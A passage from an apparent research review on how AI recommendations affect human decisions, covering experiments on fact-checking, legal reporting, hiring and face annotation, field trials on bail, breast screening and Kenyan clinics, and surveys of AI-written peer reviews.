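Advice can change people's decisions without changing their overall accuracy. Suppose people get 70 of 100 cases right working alone, and also get 70 right with advice from a model that is right on 80. Splitting the cases by whether the model was right could show that the advice gained them some correct answers on the 80 cases and lost them the same number on the other 20.

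| | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cases where the model is right | 60 right | 68 right |
| 20 cases where the model is wrong | 10 right | 2 right |

Here the advice corrected eight errors and caused eight new ones. People with advice still got 12 cases wrong that the model got right, which is under-reliance. In the bottom row, where the model was wrong, people with advice made 18 errors, but people alone already made 10, because the cases a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. Only the drop in correct answers from 10 to 2 shows over-reliance, so the experiment needs an unaided group even for the cases the model gets wrong.

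Guo and colleagues' distinction between how often and in which cases people follow a model also matters here. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions. If a reviewer follows seven of its recommendations, the reviewer's score depends on which seven they follow.

| Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Decisions right |
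|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The acceptance rate is 70 percent in every row. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report accuracy and reliance together. Otherwise, two changes to a tool, such as two kinds of explanation, can look equally good even though one works by increasing people's reliance on the model and the other by reducing it.

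Experiments also differ in when people see the advice. In some, people answer first, then see the recommendation, then give a final answer. This shows which answers the advice changed, but people may stick to their first answer. In others, people see the case and the recommendation together, as many reviewers do at work. This difference in timing alone can change the results.

### Fact-checking with more and less help

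*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports a set of these experiments. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the ground truth.

The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old system, with extra training for fact-checking. It broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict, which was right for 87.7 percent of the sentences. The 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, were right 75.1 percent of the time. Taking the majority answer of several people for each sentence raised this to 80.6 percent.

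People did better than the model, however, on the sentences where the model was least confident. To measure confidence, the researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and calculated the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. For 280 sentences, that share was 62 percent or less. The model was right on 60.5 percent of these, while the majority answer of unaided people was right on 71.3 percent. Sending the 280 sentences to people and leaving the other 1,638 to the model gave 89.3 percent accuracy overall, better than either alone. The researchers picked the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences on which they scored the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

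Next they tested whether the model could help people judge the sentences for which it had low confidence, on which it did worse than people. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, judged these sentences. One group worked without the model's output. The other nine each saw a different selection from it, ranging from bare search results to a complete fact-check with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. The table gives the accuracy of three groups on the 280 sentences.

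| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45 percent is a calculation from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3 percent for the unaided group in one chart, but its appendix gives 67.3, which is the figure that fits the two columns.)

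When the model's verdict was right, seeing the quotations alone helped people, and seeing the model's reasoning and verdict as well helped them more. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations alone did no detectable harm, but people who also saw the reasoning and verdict did much worse than people who saw nothing. The researchers had thought that people might instead benefit from seeing errors in the model's reasoning.

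The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the overall ranking. Across all 280 sentences, showing quotations without a verdict was the only kind of help that reliably beat working alone. But the 3.5-point gap between the two assisted groups in the table could easily be due to chance.

The ranking also depends on how often the model is right. Compared with the quotations alone, the reasoning and verdict added about 7 points when the model was right and took away about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, showing the verdict would be better for a model that is right more than about 74 percent of the time. Some of the fuller versions did work better than quotations on sentences where the model was more confident, but the model alone did better still on those sentences, so there was little reason to ask people.

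Every kind of help made people slower, and bare search results, which did not improve accuracy, took the longest to use. One group saw two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts. Its accuracy was 64.9 percent, the lowest of the ten groups, though not reliably below that of people working alone. This group had twice as much text to read as any other and may have ignored it. In a separate test, the researchers offered to double people's pay for the hour if they were at least 80 percent accurate. The offer did not reliably raise overall accuracy, and people still followed wrong verdicts when they saw the reasoning.

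In a further round, the researchers collected enough answers from people shown quotations to use majority answers again. These were right for 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences. Combined with the model's verdicts on the rest, they gave 91.3 percent accuracy overall, compared with 89.3 percent when people had no help. Practice could explain part of the difference, because the round with quotations was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3 percent figure came from the first round.

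A later round suggests that it did. By then, unaided people's accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Sending the low-confidence sentences to unaided people gave 90.3 percent accuracy overall, and giving those people quotations raised it only to 90.5 percent. On the 280 low-confidence sentences alone, quotations made no reliable difference. Showing people the AI's complete output, including its verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy on those sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent.

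The same kind of help had therefore become useless or harmful to people who were better at the task. Perhaps they could now find good sources themselves, so the quotations added less, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Better raters may also have been more likely to come back, in which case practice is only part of the explanation.

### Giving arguments instead of an answer

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested another way to avoid steering people towards one verdict. European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report has to explain why the content is illegal, which is a legal judgment most users are not trained to make. The researchers asked 450 people in Germany to make this judgment on an imitation social network. Each person saw twelve invented posts, two of them illegal,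 and had to choose the right provision of German law.

A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For both assisted groups, the assistant was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. For the group that saw arguments for and against, the assistant's error was to give the stronger arguments to the incorrect provision.

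When the assistant was wrong, 46 percent of people who saw a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74 percent of those who saw arguments. When it was right, 86.7 percent of the single-suggestion group and 82 percent of the arguments group chose correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments took longer to use. When the assistant was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments and 204 seconds with a single suggestion.

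Taking these percentages at face value, arguments lead to more correct choices if the assistant is wrong more than about one time in seven. The accuracy analysis compared only the two assisted groups, so it shows which design misleads people less, but not how much either improves on working alone. It is also unclear why arguments worked here when opposing fact-checks had failed at DeepMind. One possible reason is that these participants could look up short points about each provision instead of reading two full cases.

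Sekwenz and colleagues also varied how far the assistant's wrong suggestions were from the right answer. For a post that incited hatred, for example, the assistant might suggest the law against incitement to crime, a near miss, or an irrelevant law about private images. Near misses reduced people's accuracy the most and irrelevant suggestions the least, presumably because people could see that the irrelevant ones made no sense. Two assistants with the same error rate could therefore do very different amounts of harm. An ordinary accuracy score would not show this difference, and a score that gave partial credit for near misses would rate the more harmful assistant higher.

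Participants also had to explain their choice of provision and recommend what the platform should do. Independent raters found no reliable difference in quality between the three groups' explanations. When the assistant wrongly suggested an overly broad provision, 91.7 percent of participants given arguments recommended a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5 percent of those given a single suggestion. That difference may be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that better legal classification led to milder action.

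### Whether people try less with a better model

An older experiment raised the possibility that a more accurate AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a mathematical model of someone who can either accept a machine's advice or make an effort to find the right answer. The better the machine, the less often the effort seems worthwhile. Dell'Acqua assumes that effort always succeeds. Decisions are therefore perfect with a useless machine, because the person always makes the effort, and with a perfect machine, because its advice is never wrong. Any machine in between leads to some errors.

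He then hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each. The job needed mathematical ability, and he built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which candidates were good enough. Each recruiter worked with no algorithm or with one of three, and he told those who had an algorithm how accurate it was. The two imperfect algorithms came from a 2020 study in which software engineers had competed to predict the same test scores. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards the results.

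| Algorithm | Accuracy alone | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

(The figures for recruiters with an algorithm are estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters and between applications.)

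The evidence is thin for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that recruiters did better with the weaker algorithm than with the stronger one. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger on a ten-point scale that also factored in recruiters' confidence in each decision, but its statistical significance was borderline. The difference in time is much clearer, although recruiters with the weaker algorithm did not open significantly more of the information in each application.

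Recruiters with the stronger algorithm lost accuracy by overriding correct recommendations, so "falling asleep" is also an odd description of what went wrong there. A recruiter who accepted all of the algorithm's advice without reading anything would have been right 85 percent of the time, 11 points more often than the recruiters actually were. They overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations. To end up 11 points less accurate than the algorithm, they must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one in about 18 of those cases, and a wrong answer with a right one in only about 8. Even recruiters who knew that their algorithm was almost never wrong overrode it 15 percent of the time.

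The main problem with the stronger algorithm was that recruiters relied on it too little. A lack of effort in deciding when to override it may have made this worse. The experiment is weak evidence that a company should choose a less accurate model, but better evidence that a more accurate one may bring no benefit, since ten extra points of accuracy did not improve the recruiters' decisions.

### When false alarms are cheap to reject

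A model's mistakes also differ in how much work they create for the reviewer. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied people who draw boxes around faces in videos so that software can blur them. Recall matters most in this task, because a face missed in a single frame can reveal who someone is.

The researchers divided 78 professional annotators into three equal groups. One worked without AI. Another received boxes from a "restrained" tool, which had high precision because it marked only faces it detected with high confidence. The third received boxes from a "zealous" tool, which had high recall but raised more false alarms. Each annotator worked on 24 half-minute videos. The table uses the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high.

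| Tool | F1 of tool alone | F1 of annotators | Hours per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

The zealous tool scored lower than the other on the usual measure, but annotators who used it reached the same quality in 20 percent less time and with higher recall. Both groups with a tool did better than either the tool alone or unaided annotators, which is a clear case of complementarity.

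The reason is that a missing face takes more work to correct than a false one. An annotator can delete a false face from an entire video with two clicks, but adding a missing face means drawing a box and adjusting it as the person moves, possibly over hundreds of frames. Trębacz and colleagues made the opposite choice for their code reviewer, where a false alarm takes far longer to dismiss.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of recall. The researchers had designed the zealous tool for human use after watching annotators work, and it removed duplicate boxes and boxes that appeared for only a few frames. The restrained tool used a standard method meant for full automation. Some of the time saved may come from removing these boxes rather than from recall. The ground truth is also slightly circular, because the researchers built it by combining the annotators' own work, though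 an expert then corrected it.

The annotators later did twelve more videos without any AI. Those who had used the restrained tool were slower than both other groups, mainly because of the less experienced annotators, and had lower recall than those who had used the zealous tool. Xu and colleagues suggest that two or three weeks of seeing the restrained tool's incomplete work had lowered the annotators' standards. If so, recommendations can affect a reviewer's decisions long after they stop, and an experiment that ends with the last recommendation will miss this effect.

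Right after using the tools, annotators in both groups said AI made the task easier. After returning to manual work, they preferred the manual method in several respects, although they had been slower and less accurate with it. They may have favored whatever they had done most recently. They were also earning a fixed hourly wage, so saving time benefited their employer more than them.

### Results across many experiments

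In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two would alone, according to *Human-AI Complementarity*. Combinations are more likely to succeed when people are better than the AI to begin with, or when the AI does only part of a task.

The experiments above mostly fit this pattern. People using the 85 percent hiring algorithm did much worse than the algorithm alone, while people using the 75 percent one did about as well as the algorithm. In the face-marking task, where people and tools performed about equally well on their own, the combination beat both. DeepMind's fact-checkers benefited from help on the sentences where they were already better than the model, and the most successful kind of help only found sources and left the verdict to them.

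People who do worse than the model alone can still benefit from its advice, and people usually do better with advice than without it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The datasets covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. Compared with people working alone, people with advice were about 5.5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, advice raised accuracy by about 3 points on average.

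People missed most of the possible gain from the AI's advice. The AI correctly disagreed with a person's own judgment in 21 percent of cases, and people changed their minds in only 34 percent of these. It disagreed and was wrong in another 13 percent of cases, and people kept their own answer in 80 percent of these. Under-reliance was therefore a much larger problem than over-reliance: in every 100 decisions, people rejected advice that would have corrected them about 14 times and accepted advice that misled them about 3 times.

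That result is quite different from DeepMind's, where wrong verdicts misled many people. The design may be one reason, since people who have already committed to an answer are harder to persuade. DeepMind's researchers also showed people a full written argument for the verdict, and they deliberately chose sentences the model was unsure about. Neither result alone shows that people in general trust AI too much or too little.

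Adding explanations, a popular remedy for both problems, has a poor record. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others suggesting that in most studies explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. In one of the datasets Berger and colleagues used, expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with advice alone.

Berger and colleagues propose not showing the AI's advice to reviewers. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer. Using the recorded answers of unaided people, they calculated that this would have been more accurate than showing people the advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time, about twice as often as people accepted such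 advice when they saw it.

The method needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, and some of its advantage presumably comes from that extra work. When the AI is wrong, the method does about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often makes the same mistake. It also suits only recommendations that are verdicts, since a reviewer who never sees a comment about a fault in a program cannot learn from it where the fault is.

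### How far the results carry over to real reviewing

Many participants in these experiments were paid members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for an hour or two. A recommendation can give them a great deal of information that a specialist would already have. DeepMind's results changed when its raters gained some experience, and professional reviewers may have years of it. The recruiters, face annotators and dermatologists are closer to real reviewers, but their mistakes also had no consequences for a patient, a job applicant or a company.

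The need for ground truth also limits which cases researchers can use. DeepMind discarded every sentence that any of its trained fact-checkers thought did not need checking, which probably removed some borderline cases. Reviewers of scientific papers have to decide whether a result is important enough to publish, and no answer key exists for that. More tasks will lack an answer key as models improve, because researchers will find it harder to recruit experts whose answers are clearly better than the model's.

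Researchers often set the model's error rate themselves. In the experiment on illegal content, the assistant was wrong half the time, whereas a tool sold to the public would presumably be wrong less often. Reweighting the separate results for right and wrong advice, as in the calculations above about when to show a verdict, corrects for this only if people treat each recommendation the same way however reliable the model is. But the recruiters followed the weaker algorithm about half the time and the stronger one about three-quarters of the time. Someone who rarely sees a tool make a mistake may also be less likely to notice the next one.

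Most of these experiments ask people to decide a fixed list of cases and count every error equally. In code review, by contrast, the tool selects which problems to raise, the reviewer decides how long to spend on them, and nobody may ever learn about a fault that both missed. Trials on live cases include more of these pressures and consequences, but researchers are usually less sure of the right answers.

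## What trials on real decisions show

In real cases, a decision often prevents researchers from learning the outcome they need to score it. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court if released. Outcomes are known only for the defendants the judge released, who are mostly the ones the judge considered safe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decisions determine which cases get a label, meaning a known right answer. Similarly, a company doesn't learn how the job applicants it rejects would have performed.

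### Measuring a change in errors without counting the errors

Suppose a judge can either release people on a signed promise to return or demand cash bail, a deposit paid before release. The judge makes a mistake by releasing someone on a promise who then commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would not have committed a crime without it. The judge decides 100 cases without AI recommendations and another 100 with them.

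| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 56 | 60 |
| Released, new crime | 14 | 16 |
| Cash bail, behavior if released unknown | 30 | 24 |

The middle row contains only mistakes, but the bottom row mixes necessary and unnecessary bail in unknown proportions, so the judge made between 14 and 44 mistakes without recommendations and between 16 and 40 with them. These ranges overlap so much that the figures seem useless for deciding whether the recommendations helped.

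They become useful if a coin toss determined which cases came with a recommendation. The two groups should then contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Call that number N. Without recommendations, the judge released 56 of these people and demanded unnecessary bail from the other N − 56. With recommendations, the judge demanded it from N − 60. Whatever N is, the recommendations prevented four unnecessary demands for bail. They also led to two more crimes by released people, so mistakes fell by two overall, even though nobody knows how many there were. (A real trial would need far more than 200 cases to rule out chance.)

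Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If an unnecessary demand for bail is w times as bad as a crime by a released person, the total loss changes by 2 − 4w. The recommendations are an improvement only if w is above one half.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a general method. The method suits courts because a judge still makes every decision, and researchers randomize only whether the judge receives a recommendation. It also works when the judge relies on things the researchers never recorded, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom.

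The method also assumes that every case has some chance of coming with a recommendation and some chance of coming without one. It assumes that the recommendation affects what the defendant does only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told defendants their scores and the warning changed their behavior. Finally, it assumes that recommendations in earlier cases don't affect later decisions. This last assumption is probably the weakest, since a judge who sees scores in half of all cases might learn what produces a high score and apply that to the other half. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more credible.

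The algorithm alone is harder to score because it never made a decision in the trial, but researchers know what it recommended in every case. Where its recommendation matched the judge's decision, the two were equally right or wrong. Where it recommended bail and the judge released the person, researchers can see whether the person committed a crime. Only where it recommended release and the judge demanded bail do they not know what the person would have done if released. They can calculate the algorithm's worst and best possible results by assuming first that all of these people would have committed a crime, and then that none would have. Comparing the two random groups can narrow that range.

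### Bail recommendations in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The recommendations came from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula much simpler than a modern AI model. It uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

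A longer version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the case counts. When the judge did not see the formula's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 30 percent of cases, and the formula was harsher in about two-thirds of those. Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement to 24.5 percent. The judge demanded bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation.

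This extra agreement did not make the decisions detectably better. Using new crime as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in crimes by released people, in unnecessary bail or in the two combined. They also estimated that showing the recommendation only for people with high scores on all three risks would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

Following the formula alone would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did, with no clear difference in crimes by released people. The judge was clearly better than the formula if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. Below that weight, including when the two errors count equally, the evidence is ambiguous, so it does not show that the formula makes more errors overall. In the 2024 version, the threshold for violent crime is only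 0.35, which makes the case against the formula much stronger. Recommendations from the language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each person, were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

These results cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, which show that the recommendations changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, for example, 45 percent avoided cash bail when the court had the recommendation, compared with 58 percent when it did not. But 28 percent of all defendants whose cases came with a recommendation committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed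 court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The first is that the scores predicted poorly, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail itself had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave without bail but not with it. If so, even perfect recommendations could have improved the behavior of only those people.

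The second explanation also shows a limit of scoring decisions by what would have happened after release. Requiring bail counts as correct if the person would have committed a crime when released without it, even if the person pays and commits the crime anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only behavior after release without bail, because also considering behavior when bail is required would take stronger assumptions. A tool could therefore improve decisions on this measure without preventing any crime.

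### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers can also compare what happens to the people in each group, without working out the right decision in any single case. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial did this, measuring both the cancers that radiologists found and the labor that the software saved.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly divided 105,934 women in southwest Sweden into two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, a program called Transpara first rated each scan's risk of cancer. One radiologist then read each scan rated low or intermediate, and two read each scan rated high. The program also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

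Screening also has a selective labels problem. A woman whose scan looks normal doesn't get a biopsy, so a missed cancer stays hidden until symptoms or a later scan reveal it. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers.

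| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

(The fourth and last rows are calculations from the published figures.)

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. These results are more persuasive together, because a lighter workload would not justify missing more cancers, and finding more cancers might not justify doubling the staff.

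The results for interval cancers narrowly rule out the harm the researchers had specified, an increase of more than 20 percent with AI, but they do not establish that AI reduced these cancers. The estimate was a 12 percent reduction, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. Most of that increase comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and little from the 11 or so fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have given the groups roughly equal numbers of cancers, so the standard group probably still had some undetected cancers. The next screening round may catch many of these in time, and others might never cause any harm.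 Finding either kind raises sensitivity, but finding a harmless one, known as overdiagnosis, exposes a woman to treatment she did not need.

The types of cancer found suggest that the extra cases in the AI group were not all harmless. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is when treatment is likely to help most. The AI group also had 23 more cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, about half of them high-grade and none in the lowest grade. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

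The trial also tested the risk ratings, the highlighting and the new division of labor together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It is better evidence for the whole arrangement than for the recommendations that radiologists saw.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) tested a language model on live cases at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The patients were seen by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of a doctor's work in Kenya. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the consultation and respond with advice and a color: green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officers could ignore the tool.

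The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. They randomized officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool would still know it when seeing later patients. This avoids the weakest assumption in the Wisconsin trial, although officers at the same clinic could still have learned from each other.

Research assistants called the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) in the other.

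After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 of the 1,489 patients were in the AI group. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted result is good evidence of benefit or harm. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller improvement.

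Physicians reviewed the officers' records of 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 70 percent higher with AI. Agweyu and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of better care as well as better notes, which may be too generous, since officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. The researchers found no reliable difference in the correct use of antibiotics, the treatment of high blood pressure or the referral of malnourished children.

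The physicians examined 1,000 pieces of the tool's advice that came with red alerts and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The physicians thought the officer's choice about following the advice was justified in 28.4 percent of cases. Outcomes may therefore have stayed the same partly because officers relied too little on good advice. Another likely reason is that, for many patients, a consultation cannot affect whether they recover.

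The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and unlike MASAI, the trial gave no sign that the tool saved the professionals any time. Running the model cost only about four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with AI, but the researchers made that comparison only after the trial and did not count the full cost of owning the system.

### How far the result of a trial carries

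A trial on live cases shows whether one tool helped the people who used it in one workflow. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In one, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cancers found by about 4 percent. In the other, from Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, AI support increased it by about 14 percent. Averaging these with MASAI's 29 percent increase gives 13 percent, but the review advises against using that figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

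Trials can also finish too late to guide the decision that prompted them. The Wisconsin trial began in 2017, and its final report appeared in January 2024. By then the court had been receiving the score in every eligible case for four years. A county manager, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), had announced that change in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. MASAI's last main results came out in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women joined. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear.

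The Kenyan researchers enrolled all their patients in three months and followed each for two weeks. GPT-4o was already an old model when a journal accepted their paper in June 2026, and they describe their findings as a "temporal benchmark". The short follow-up also misses slower effects, such as a loss of skill among people who get used to the tool. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study only compared results before and after adoption, so something other than AI could have caused the decline.

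Old trial data can help assess a new model. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can estimate how well any algorithm would have decided the recorded cases on its own, and they used it to test Llama 3 without showing its answers to a judge. The method cannot estimate how a judge would have responded to the new algorithm's recommendations, and Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters showed that people may not treat a new model like the old one.

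## What people say is useful: surveys on AI reviews of scientific papers

Asking people whether a new model helps them is quicker than running a trial. The largest surveys of this kind concern peer review, in which experts called referees criticize a submitted paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. When a model also writes a review, the conference committee uses it to decide whether to accept the paper, and the authors use it to decide what to change, so the same review can be useful to one group and useless to the other.

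### The AAAI-26 pilot

The AI conference AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and its committee had over 28,000 members. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes how the organizers added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. In five stages, it examined each paper's problem and contribution, presentation, experiments, mathematics and algorithms (for correctness), and significance. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations to accept or reject.

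Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each AI or human review they saw. They rated their agreement with statements such as "This review overemphasized minor issues" from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The organizers received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. The table gives the difference between the average ratings of AI and human reviews on eight of the nine criteria the organizers compared.

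| Criterion | Gap in points | Which reviews did better |
|---|---|---|
| Finding technical errors | 0.67 | AI |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 | AI |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 | AI |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 | AI |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 | AI |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | 0.38 | Human |
| Not making technical errors | 0.22 | Human |
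| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 | Human |

Overall, 53.9 percent of respondents called the AI reviews useful and 20.2 percent did not, while 61.5 percent expected AI reviews to be useful in future. But 55.6 percent of committee members said the AI review had not changed their evaluation of the paper, and only 13.8 percent said it had.

### How all of these answers can be true

A long review can find more errors than a short one and also make more. Suppose a referee makes five criticisms, four of them correct, and a model makes twenty, sixteen of them correct. Both have a precision of 80 percent, but the model has found four times as many real problems and made four times as many mistakes. A reader can therefore be right to rate the model higher both for finding errors and for making them. If most of the extra criticisms are small, the reader can also be right to say that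 the model overemphasizes minor issues. The respondents' written comments fit this explanation. Nitpicking, excessive length and factual errors were among the five most common complaints about the AI reviews, although the most common was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

The gap between the 53.9 percent who found the reviews useful and the 13.8 percent who said their evaluation had changed is harder to explain. The first figure covers authors and committee members, and the second covers only the committee, so a more favorable view among authors could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Authors gave only 575 of the 2,009 responses about AI reviews. Even if all 575 called the reviews useful, about 35 percent of committee members must have done so too, assuming that nearly everyone answered the question, and that is more than twice 13.8 percent.

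Many committee members therefore found the AI reviews useful even though their own evaluation stayed the same. An AI review can confirm what a committee member already thought, or give the authors good advice that has no bearing on acceptance. In decision theory terms, such a review has value but little marginal value for the committee member's verdict. The statement respondents rated, "Overall, AAAI-26 AI reviews were useful", also didn't specify useful to whom, so they could agree with it because the reviews seemed to help somebody else.

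It is also hard to say whether 13.8 percent is low without knowing how often one more human review changes a committee member's mind. The organizers did not ask whether the evaluations had changed for the better. If they had, a review that costs less than a dollar would be improving one evaluation in seven, which would be a bargain. The organizers also sent the questionnaire when people first received the reviews, so some respondents may have answered before the committee discussed the paper.

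### What authors did with AI reviews

Leblanc and Picek (2026), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, asked authors at two much smaller events what they had done with an AI review. The events were LifeCLEF 2025, which runs competitions on identifying species, and the Computer Vision Winter Workshop 2026. Each paper received one labeled review from ChatGPT, which used GPT-4o for LifeCLEF and the newer GPT-5.2 for the workshop. The organizers ignored these reviews when deciding which papers to accept. About a third of the authors, 56 in all, responded to the survey.

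| Authors' answers | LifeCLEF (30 authors) | Workshop (26 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI review was useful | 73% | 96% |
| It raised issues that the human reviews missed | 83% | 77% |
| The human reviews raised issues that it missed | 83% | 81% |
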